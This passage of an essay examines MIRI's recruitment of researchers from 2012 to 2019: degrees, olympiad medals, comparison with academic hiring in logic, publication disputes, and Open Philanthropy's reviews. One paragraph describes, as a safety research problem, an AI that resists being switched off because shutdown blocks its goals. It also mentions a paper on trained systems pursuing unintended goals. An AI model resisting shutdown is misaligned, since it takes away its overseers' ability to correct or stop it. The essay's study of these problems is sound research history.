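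At least eight of the ten had nevertheless worked on logic or logical uncertainty before MIRI hired them, mostly with MIRI or on its problems, at workshops, in joint papers or on its forum. Eisenstat's research at Waterloo is the clearest exception. The last column of the table therefore mainly records contact with MIRI, and is not evidence that MIRI was hiring established logicians.

"Logical Induction" suggests that a lack of formal training in logic was no great handicap on at least one hard problem. Its main author had trained in combinatorics, and only one of its five authors had been in a logic program. But the paper draws as much on probability and computation as on logic, and a team with more logicians might have found other results.

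It is more surprising that MIRI mentioned no philosophy degree for any of the ten, given how much of the work lay in making confused questions precise. Soares later wrote a paper on decision theory, "Cheating Death in Damascus", with Ben Levinstein. MIRI (2019) noted that The Journal of Philosophy, which philosophers had once voted the second-best journal in their field, had accepted it. That is a good result for someone with bachelor's degrees in computer science and economics, though Levinstein was an academic philosopher.

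MIRI staff member Katja Grace was not a theorist, though she had relevant training as "sometimes a PhD student" in logic, computation and methodology at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Medals and the other criteria of 2012

Muehlhauser's first criterion in 2012 was mathematical ability at the level of an IMO medallist. Bárász, the only person in the table with an announced IMO result, had a perfect score but apparently never started the job. Herreshoff has the next best record, with two honorable mentions in the Putnam. Honorable mentions go to a few dozen entrants ranked just below the top 25, out of several thousand. Soares had won only regional contests.

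MIRI had good reason to mention medals, and did so when it announced Bárász, so its silence about the others is some evidence that they had none. The evidence is not strong, because people differ in what they say about themselves. A commenter on *Building toward a Friendly AI team* had noticed that the most able people often played down their ability, and guessed that many who did well on the Putnam thought they had been lucky.

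Even if none of the ten had a medal, they could all have been good enough to win one. If only one in nine people at that level has a medal, the same invented figure as in the earlier example of the 2012 criteria, the chance that none of ten such people has one is (8/9)^10, or about 31%. The absence of medals is therefore quite compatible with MIRI having met its own standard. It is also what one would expect if MIRI had quietly dropped the standard, so we can't tell from the table which happened.

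The table shows that MIRI did not find most of its theorists through contest lists. It includes only one IMO medallist, and a recruiter working down a list of medallists would have hired more.

A perfect score without a doctorate is not very unusual. Agarwal and colleagues found that over half of the top 500 performers at the international science olympiads earned a PhD, so a large minority did not. Bárász had gone to Google after his master's degree.

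Soares, Herreshoff and Eisenstat also came to MIRI from Google, and Critch had worked for the trading firm Jane Street. Muehlhauser had worried about losing theorists to such employers, but at least at the point of hiring, people were moving from those employers to MIRI.

Leaving such a job is decent evidence of commitment to reducing AI risk, another of Muehlhauser's criteria, and the table contains no other evidence of that commitment. Leaving MIRI is poor evidence that someone lacks it. For example, AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in AI safety developed by Issa Rice, also lists Critch at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, both of which work on the same dangers. A list of degrees and jobs doesn't show whether someone is trustworthy, altruistic or unusually rational.

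In 2012 one commenter complained that none of MIRI's core staff seemed to have any interesting accomplishments in mathematics, and that their talk of elite mathematicians was "lame signaling". The complaint was rude, but an institute whose only researcher has no degree may indeed find it hard to tell which mathematicians are good. The workshops helped, because visitors such as Christiano could check each other's proofs. By the end of 2015 MIRI also had three people with mathematics doctorates to help judge later candidates.

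### The programmers hired from 2017

MIRI's research staff also included people it hired mainly to write software. Their records are a useful comparison because MIRI had openly set a lower mathematical standard for them. The names come from *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* and MIRI's summer update (2018), *December 2018 newsletter* and 2019 fundraising post.

| Recruit | Announced | Education | Earlier work |
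|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Liptrap | 2017 | PhD in mathematics, UC Santa Barbara | Google, bioinformatics at UC Berkeley |
| Nick Tarleton | 2017 | Studied computer science and decision science, Carnegie Mellon | Lead architect, Quixey |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2018 | Studied computer science, Australian National University | PayPal, Triplebyte |
| Ben Weinstein-Raun | 2018 | Bachelor's in computer engineering, Virginia Tech | Cruise Automation, Counsyl |
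| Edward Kmett | 2018 | Not stated | Haskell libraries |
| James Payor | 2018 | Studied mathematics and computer science, MIT | Draftable |
| Evan Hubinger | 2019 | Not stated | OpenAI internship, Google, Yelp, Ripple |
| Jeremy Schlatter | 2019 | Not stated | Google, OpenAI |
| Rafe Kennedy | 2019 | Master's in physics and philosophy, Oxford | NStack, independent research |
| Seraphina Nix | 2019, to start in 2020 | Mathematics major, Oberlin | Student research in physics and machine learning |

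One of these ten had an announced doctorate, compared with three of the ten theorists. The difference is only two people, and it is in the expected direction.

Liptrap's thesis was on the category theory behind topological quantum computing, a proposed way of building quantum computers that resist errors. Category theory was one of the graduate subjects on Helm's list. Although this arguably made Liptrap's doctorate closer than Critch's to what MIRI had told would-be theorists to study, MIRI hired him as an engineer.

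Payor held a silver medal from the International Olympiad in Informatics, the programming equivalent of the IMO. He joined MIRI six years after Muehlhauser had sought an olympiad medallist in mathematics. He was the only person in either table whom MIRI both credited with an international olympiad medal and hired.

The line between theorist and programmer was not always clear. Hubinger had designed a programming language called Coconut, but he had also written "Risks from Learned Optimization" with Garrabrant and three others. The paper is about whether a system trained for one goal might come to pursue another, and Garrabrant thought it about as important as his own main exposition of MIRI's problems. Hubinger planned to continue that research at MIRI. Counting him as a theorist makes three doctorates among 11 hires.

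LaVictoire and Tarleton both came from Quixey, a small search start-up, and Tarleton had attended the first summer fellows program. Two hires from one company are a noticeable share of such a small team, though this could easily be a coincidence.

### How much the counts can bear

Moving a few people across the boundary changes the share of doctorates a good deal.

| Who counts | Doctorates | Share |
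|---|---|---|
| The ten theorists | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| The same, if Demski counts as a PhD | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| The ten theorists, Yudkowsky and Bárász | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| The ten theorists and ten programmers | 4 of 20 | 20% |

On any of these counts, it is fairly safe to say that most of MIRI's researchers had no known doctorate. Fifteen of the 35 participants in the 2013 workshops (43%) had one, but the difference is too small to be sure that MIRI hired a smaller share of people with doctorates than it invited. A single extra PhD among the theorists would nearly close the gap.

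The counts also exclude short-term posts. Ryan Carey, a data scientist, joined the machine learning team in 2016 as an assistant research fellow, a junior position lasting one or two years. Interns sometimes did theoretical work too. In 2015 Jack Gallagher began to formalise some of MIRI's tools in type theory, and Kaya Stechly helped write up new results.

MIRI also did not announce everyone it hired. In December 2019 it expected to have 20 research staff by February. The seven active theorists of 2017, Soares and the ten programmers add up to 18, so even if nobody had left, at least two people are missing from the tables. They could be engineers, but one or two unannounced mathematicians would matter in a group of ten.

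Rice's database, last updated in 2023, names 178 people with some connection to MIRI but doesn't give their degrees. It includes donors, operations staff, and advisers such as the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, so counting the professors in it would give a misleadingly flattering picture of the research team.

MIRI wrote that Herreshoff received a bachelor's degree and that Weinstein-Raun "holds" one, but that Eisenstat, Payor, Tarleton and Shlegeris "studied" somewhere. "Studied" may refer to an unfinished degree or may just be a looser way of describing a finished one.

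Biographies written for the public tend to mention whatever sounds best. An information sheet that MIRI produced after Soares became director introduced him, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein through their papers and roles, and listed no degrees for them. The next page gave much fuller credentials for two advisers: Russell's professorships and more than 150 papers, and the physicist Max Tegmark's nine publications with over 500 citations each.

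### Research associates

Research associates could keep their other jobs, so MIRI could work with people it had little chance of hiring. Stuart Armstrong had a doctorate in mathematics from Oxford and worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Ramana Kumar was at the AI company DeepMind and had earlier links to Cambridge and Data61, an Australian research organisation. He and Garrabrant wrote "Thoughts on Human Models", which argues for prioritising safety methods that work well without a model of humans.

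Paul Christiano had an IMO silver medal, which none of the ten theorists is known to have had. He was also doing much the same work as a staff member would. When Holden Karnofsky asked in October 2013 what Christiano was doing, Muehlhauser answered that he had been developing the probability scheme from the first workshop, according to Open Philanthropy's record of the meeting. Yudkowsky was still the only full-time theorist, so leaving Christiano out makes the early research group look much weaker than it was.

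Vanessa Kosoy, an associate, had no stronger an academic record than the staff. She had a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Tel Aviv University and worked as an algorithm engineer. She developed an approach to AI safety based on learning theory, the mathematics of how well a system can learn from limited experience, and presented a paper on it at a workshop of a major machine learning conference in 2019. Around the end of 2018, Demski stopped treating learning and decision-making as separate problems and moved towards an approach similar to hers.

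Soares, Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen had all been associates before they became full-time researchers. Those who stayed associates more often had established careers elsewhere, so a comparison of the two groups partly reflects who was able to leave a job. Armstrong's doctorate shows that MIRI's problems could interest an Oxford-trained mathematician, but not that MIRI could have persuaded one to move to Berkeley and work on them full time.

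## How MIRI's hiring compared with academic hiring in logic and mathematics

Armstrong could help MIRI while keeping his job at Oxford, but most young mathematicians don't have a permanent job. To get one at an American university, they normally start with a doctorate, which takes five or six years and ends in a thesis of original research. They then take a postdoctoral post, or "postdoc", which pays them to do research for two or three years, often with some teaching. Many take a second postdoc before they get a "tenure-track" job, which can become permanent.

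Mathematics departments usually advertise tenure-track jobs. Applicants send a list of publications, a research plan and letters from three or four mathematicians who know their work. A committee of professors picks a few finalists, who each visit for a day or two to give a talk and meet the department. Whoever gets the job has about six years to build a research record. Outside experts then assess that record, and the university decides whether to make the job permanent.

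MIRI could hire much faster than academic departments in logic and mathematics. Soares went to his first workshop in December 2013 and joined the staff full time less than four months later.

### How many logicians there were to hire

The American Mathematical Society surveys new doctoral recipients in the mathematical sciences every year. *Report on the 2013-2014 New Doctoral Recipients* (Vélez, Maxwell and Rose, 2015) counted 1,926 of them at US universities. A third had written their theses in statistics or biostatistics, and the next largest group, 16%, in algebra or number theory. Of the 1,643 with a known job, 38% had a postdoc. Among those hired by mathematics departments that award doctorates, the share was 71%. *Report on the 2014–2015 New Doctoral Recipients* (Vélez, Barr and Rose, 2016) put that share at 75% for the next year's recipients.

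Permanent posts were harder to find. According to the *2015 Annual Survey of the Mathematical Sciences in the US*, 52% of the jobs departments were trying to fill in 2014–15 were not tenure-track. New PhDs could apply for nearly all of those. About half of the new PhDs the AMS contacted in 2015 answered a further questionnaire. Among respondents working as postdocs in the United States, 40% said they had not found a suitable permanent post.

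The AMS reports name only the largest thesis fields, and logic is not among them. The US National Science Foundation's *Doctorate recipients, by subfield of study* gives a figure for logic.

| Year | Doctorates in logic | All mathematics and statistics | Share in logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 33 | 1,817 | 1.8% |
| 2014 | 26 | 1,874 | 1.4% |
| 2015 | 21 | 1,815 | 1.2% |
| 2016 | 14 | 1,872 | 0.7% |

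The last row probably exaggerates the decline. In 2016 the number of doctorates under "general" mathematics and statistics rose from 243 to 687, while algebra, number theory and topology each fell by more than 40%. Some logic doctorates were probably counted as general too.

US universities awarded 2,004 doctorates in mathematics and statistics in 2024, the latest year available, according to *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate and sex* from NCSES, the NSF's statistics centre. NCSES changed its categories in 2021 and no longer lists logic separately. Academic jobs have become a smaller part of the market. Among new doctorate recipients with a definite job other than a postdoc, NCSES counted 256 of 350 going into academic work in 2004 and 260 of 675 in 2024.

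From 2006 to 2015, the NSF counted 243 doctorates in logic. MIRI received almost as many serious workshop applications in half a year, so logic departments were not full of people whom MIRI passed over. The pool was larger than 243, because the NSF counts logicians with doctorates in philosophy or computer science under those fields and leaves out everyone who trained abroad. But there were few enough recent American doctorates in mathematical logic that MIRI could have written to each graduate individually.

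### The two systems side by side

| | University mathematics department | MIRI, about 2013 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of candidates | Doctors and postdocs from many universities who answer an advertisement | Readers of LessWrong and HPMOR, CFAR alumni, workshop applicants and people they knew |
| Evidence of ability | Thesis, publications, letters | Work on MIRI's own problems, often in front of its staff |
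| Trial | Years as a postdoc, then about six more before tenure | One to three weeks, sometimes followed by months as an associate or intern |
| Age | Usually 30 or over for a tenure-track job | Workshop guests nearly all under 30 |
| Shared beliefs | Some agreement about which problems are interesting | Concern about AI risk, and usually sympathy with MIRI's approach |
| Teaching | Normally part of the job | None |
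| Outside checks | Journal referees, letter writers, tenure review | Forum readers and workshop guests, with few referees before 2014 |

The difference in trial length matters less than it seems. Universities hire slowly partly because they can hardly ever dismiss a tenured professor, whereas MIRI could end a job that did not work out. A finalist at a university gives a talk on finished work, but MIRI had watched Fallenstein work on unsolved problems at four workshops before hiring her. University hiring committees rely on publications and letters of recommendation for what a short visit cannot show, and many of MIRI's candidates had few of either.

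Both systems rely on personal contacts. A letter of recommendation carries more weight when the committee knows and trusts its author, and Fallenstein did much the same for Soares when she asked after him. Universities also hire people they have watched for years. Vélez and colleagues found that 14% of new doctorate holders who took academic jobs in the United States in 2014 were working at the university that had just given them their degree, and that the figure was 16% a year later. But academic contacts are spread across hundreds of departments with different tastes, so a candidate whom one department finds dull may appeal to another. MIRI's contacts were mostly in one community, and a theorist who did not appeal to MIRI had almost nowhere else to apply for the same work.

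MIRI saw freedom from teaching as one of its main advantages. Muehlhauser thought universities wasted some of the world's best research talent on teaching, grant applications and administration. That is a fair complaint, and theorists at MIRI did have more time to think. But teaching also lets professors meet able students every year at no extra cost, while MIRI had no students and had to pay for workshops and summer programs to meet similar people.

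### Why MIRI wanted people who cared about AI

Muehlhauser's best argument for recruiting from a community worried about AI, made in MIRI's review of 2013, was that people who work "just for a math journal" choose different problems. Of two people starting from the same question about self-referring programs, one might look for the assumptions that give the most elegant theorem, while the other might keep the assumptions a real AI would have to satisfy. The elegant theorem would be easier to publish but might be no use to MIRI.

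Yudkowsky went further in a 2016 email that Soares (2016) quotes in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. His example was an AI that may try to stop people using its off switch, because it cannot achieve its goals once it is off. If its designers make being switched off attractive, it may press the switch itself. "Utility indifference" is the idea of adjusting the AI's goals so that it has no preference about whether it is switched off. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein noticed that Armstrong's first proposal for doing this did not work. Yudkowsky still thought the proposal was a lot of progress, since anyone who had seen it would understand that there was a problem to solve.

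He expected the methods that finally worked to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, that would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem. He thought a difficult proof was often a sign that MIRI was still confused and was trying to use complicated results to understand the subject slightly better.

If this is right, a university is a bad place to do the work. A young logician needs publications, preferably with hard theorems, and a short proposal that turns out to be wrong won't help much with a job application. Someone who mainly wants to make AI safe can work on one anyway. Soares thought some deep problems might be badly suited to the usual methods rather than especially hard, and that MIRI's most interesting results came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". FairBot is a good example, since its proof was easy once someone thought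 to ask the question.

The argument better supports hiring people who care about AI risk than hiring people who agree with MIRI about it. Steinhardt and Amodei cared a great deal about the risk and preferred to study it with statistical methods. Muehlhauser's evidence also came from MIRI's own judgement of who had been useful. An institute that decides for itself which results matter will tend to prefer the results of people who think as it does. To find out whether it was right, MIRI needed competent readers who did not share its views, and in 2013 it had very few.

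### The Tumblr dispute over publications

In 2014, a critic writing on Tumblr as su3su2u1 called MIRI "primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization". The critic had a doctorate in physics and worked in machine learning. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had done odd jobs for MIRI some years before, defended it and collected the exchange in *Tumblr on MIRI*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex.

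The critic counted six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in MIRI's entire history, and said that most students who finish a physics doctorate publish as many papers on their own in about half the time. Hardly anyone except MIRI itself and the Future of Humanity Institute cited MIRI's papers. The critic's most cited physics paper had more citations than all of MIRI's peer-reviewed papers combined.

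Alexander replied that MIRI had spent most of its history on outreach and on AI forecasting, which had no journals of its own. MIRI was trying to create its field, whereas a physics student has decades of earlier work to build on and a large community to cite the result. Robby Bensinger of MIRI added that the institute was short of staff, that its two new researchers needed time to train, and that Yudkowsky was very slow at formal technical writing. Alexander also had some sympathy for people who avoid journals entirely. He was studying a psychiatric screening test at the time, and reckoned that the study would have taken him about two hours without the weeks of forms.

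They also disagreed about what the involvement of talented people showed. Alexander pointed to the mathematicians and computer scientists with doctorates who came to MIRI's workshops or helped with its research. The critic had been to conferences with Nobel laureates in physics, but would not claim to have worked with them. The critic considered a joint paper the real sign of a collaboration, and thought MIRI's distinguished supporters should write one with Yudkowsky if they wanted to help.

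The critic argued that MIRI wanted researchers to use its ideas, and that citations mattered as the most direct way to see whether they do, rather than for prestige. This is a good point about recruitment, because a logician who has never heard of LessWrong will most likely meet a new problem in a paper or at a conference. By publishing little, MIRI made itself hard to find for the people its other channels missed. The count was a less fair test of the theorists themselves, because MIRI had hired its first two that year.

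Neither of them said much about the other purpose of publication, finding mistakes. A research mathematician in the comments thought formal publication was important but not critical, but considered it very important to write results up properly, because "a surprising and sad number of proofs disintegrate" between a sketch and a finished document. This had just happened to MIRI with its paper on programs that cooperate.

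### Better at publishing by 2015

Journals and conferences were part of the difficulty. MIRI believed AI researchers disliked talk of general intelligence because earlier generations had overpromised and the field had suffered for it. After reviewers rejected papers whose motivation they found too strange, MIRI began submitting versions with most of the AI motivation removed and posting the full versions online.

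This worked fairly well. By the summer of 2015, MIRI had published seven peer-reviewed papers since Soares and Fallenstein arrived in early 2014, compared with the six that the critic had counted for its entire history. Most appeared at conferences, including a large general AI conference and specialised ones on logic and proof-checking software. MIRI still published much of its research plan itself, because it wanted the documents ready for the Puerto Rico meeting in January 2015 and because some contained more explanation than new results.

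Tristan Tager, a mathematics graduate student of the kind MIRI wanted to attract, told MIRI that people who knew academia would "be skeptical about MIRI's self-publishing and lack of peer review". MIRI advised donors who wanted a detailed independent assessment to wait, because many computer scientists had known about the subject for only a few months and academia moves slowly.

### Open Philanthropy's review in 2016

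Open Philanthropy, a funder, organised the first large assessment of MIRI's work in 2016 because it found the work unusually hard to judge. The review covered five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. It was also partly a test of MIRI's hiring, since Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour the work of newer staff because it wanted to know how much one more researcher would contribute.

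Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth concerned systems that reason about themselves. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Christopher Olah, and two of them read each of the four written results. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plan. "Logical Induction" was still unwritten and confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after an in-person presentation.

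Two of the advisers, Steinhardt and Amodei, had argued against MIRI's approach in 2013, and a third, Christiano, had been one of MIRI's main collaborators. Open Philanthropy avoided MIRI's older papers partly so that Christiano would not have to judge work he had helped with. The professors were a more independent check. Open Philanthropy published the reviews without the reviewers' names in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

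Most of the reviewers thought the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy's summary of its advisers' discussion compared the total output to that of "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over the course of 1-3 years". This was harsh for four papers with seven authors, even though several of the seven did not work at MIRI full time and had done other research in the period.

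The advisers thought that a supervised graduate student would have been substantially more productive than an unsupervised one. A good supervisor knows the literature, notices when a student is reinventing something, and can say which version of a problem is worth a year's work. MIRI had recruited able young people into a field with almost no senior researchers, whereas an academic department would have had senior researchers before it took on its first student. Muehlhauser had already concluded in 2013 that MIRI needed more experienced researchers.

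One paper, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did much better than the others. It covered how HOL, a system in which computers check mathematical proofs, could reason about its own proofs. The outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done this work. Kumar was a major contributor to HOL. One paper with one outside reviewer is weak evidence, but it is suggestive that the work that most impressed an academic came from a collaboration with a specialist in an established field.

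The advisers also doubted that MIRI was working on the right problems. Some thought solutions could be useful, but the group generally did not consider them crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the use of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. AI has since advanced through deep learning. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000, partly to recognize MIRI's past influence and the time its staff had spent on the review.

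### How MIRI answered

Soares had predicted most of this. Before the reviews came in, he put the chance of a good outside review at between 8% and 25% for each of the four papers. In his comments, he agreed that neither of two closely related papers on logical uncertainty was compelling on its own. He thought their value lay in the contrast between them, which had led to "Logical Induction". He had also suggested a game theory paper that he expected outsiders to like better, but the review did not include it.

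Soares's replies to particular criticisms show that outside readers could find real flaws but could also miss things. One reviewer could not be sure of the main result of a paper on forecasting because of gaps in a proof. Soares, who had expected no serious technical flaws, admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor posted the missing explanations. The same reviewer asked why the paper had not used a standard method that gives more weight to whichever forecasters have done best so far. Soares answered that the paper contained an example designed to show that method failing. In the example, answers arrive after long delays and depend on fair coin tosses, and the standard method becomes almost certain of heads after one lucky run.

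MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work. This may well have been true, and Soares deserves credit for putting numbers on his expectations beforehand. But if a bad review was only weak evidence about the quality of the work, MIRI was in the uncomfortable position of relying on its own opinion and that of people who had spent months talking to its staff, and most of those people already took its ideas seriously.

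### One very positive review

Open Philanthropy changed its mind about MIRI sooner than it had expected, and in October 2017 gave it $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017). The main new evidence was a very positive review of "Logical Induction" by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's research. By 2017 it had also made other grants in the area, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement.

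MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) presents this as a more favourable view of its technical output, which is accurate but incomplete. Most of the advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. It had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, which is a good reason to fund risky research but a much weaker reason to expect it to succeed. It also said that it would not normally make such a grant on the basis of one review.

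An expert's praise for "Logical Induction" is good evidence that MIRI had found at least a few people who could do first-rate work, but not that most of its recruits could. Open Philanthropy had questioned the results of MIRI's recruiting, but in 2019 it added $2.65 million in funding over two years, with much the same hopes and doubts as before. MIRI planned to spend some of the money on more recruiting through the summer fellows program and the workshops for computer scientists.

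### Why established logicians did not join

Hannes Leitgeb and Nik Weaver, a mathematician who has also worked on logic, each attended the first day of a 2013 workshop. Neither joined MIRI, which did not mention offering either of them a job or explain why their involvement went no further. They may never have considered joining, since both already had permanent university posts and a professor would need an exceptional reason to leave one for an institute with a yearly budget of about $1 million.

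Low pay is a poor explanation for why more young logicians didn't join MIRI. According to Slate Star Codex, MIRI offered about half of what Google did. Vélez and colleagues found that in 2014 the median starting salary for new PhDs in business and industry was $100,000 for men and $91,000 for women. For postdocs, it was $55,000 and $51,500 for nine or ten months. If Google paid at least as well as industry in general, half of a Google salary was roughly what a postdoc earned. MIRI's pay should therefore have discouraged programmers more than logicians, yet several of its theorists came from Google.

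Prestige probably mattered more. A postdoc who spent two years on problems that journal editors found strange would have had less to show the next hiring committee. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic way of communicating had made some mainstream AI researchers reluctant to work on AI risk, for fear of being associated with it. Open Philanthropy gave no examples, and its claim was about AI researchers rather than logicians, but young academics in both fields have reputations to protect.

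Some people disagreed with MIRI about the problems. One of the professors in the 2016 review had looked quickly at two or three other MIRI papers and thought the authors were "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". This reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area but not about the particular questions. Christiano's disagreement is more telling because he knew MIRI's work well and was the most optimistic of Open Philanthropy's advisers about it. He had said publicly that he strongly disagreed with many of the views behind MIRI's activities. He thought a sudden leap to superhuman AI was very unlikely, and he did not think MIRI was much better prepared for the technical difficulties than future mainstream AI researchers would be. He collaborated with MIRI for years without joining its full-time staff.

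The remaining possibility is that MIRI did not ask enough people. Recruitment usually began with a workshop application that few logicians outside its circle would have seen, at a time when many postdocs could not find permanent jobs. The Tumblr critic had recently got four graduate students from a top computer science program to help with a few days of work in exchange for pizza and beer, and thought Alexander overestimated how hard it was to attract such people. A few days' help is a much smaller commitment than a job, and the one specialist post that MIRI opened to applications, for a type theorist, stayed empty. But even Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who was already studying logic at the university nearest to MIRI's office, needed the 2015 summer program to persuade him that he was ready.
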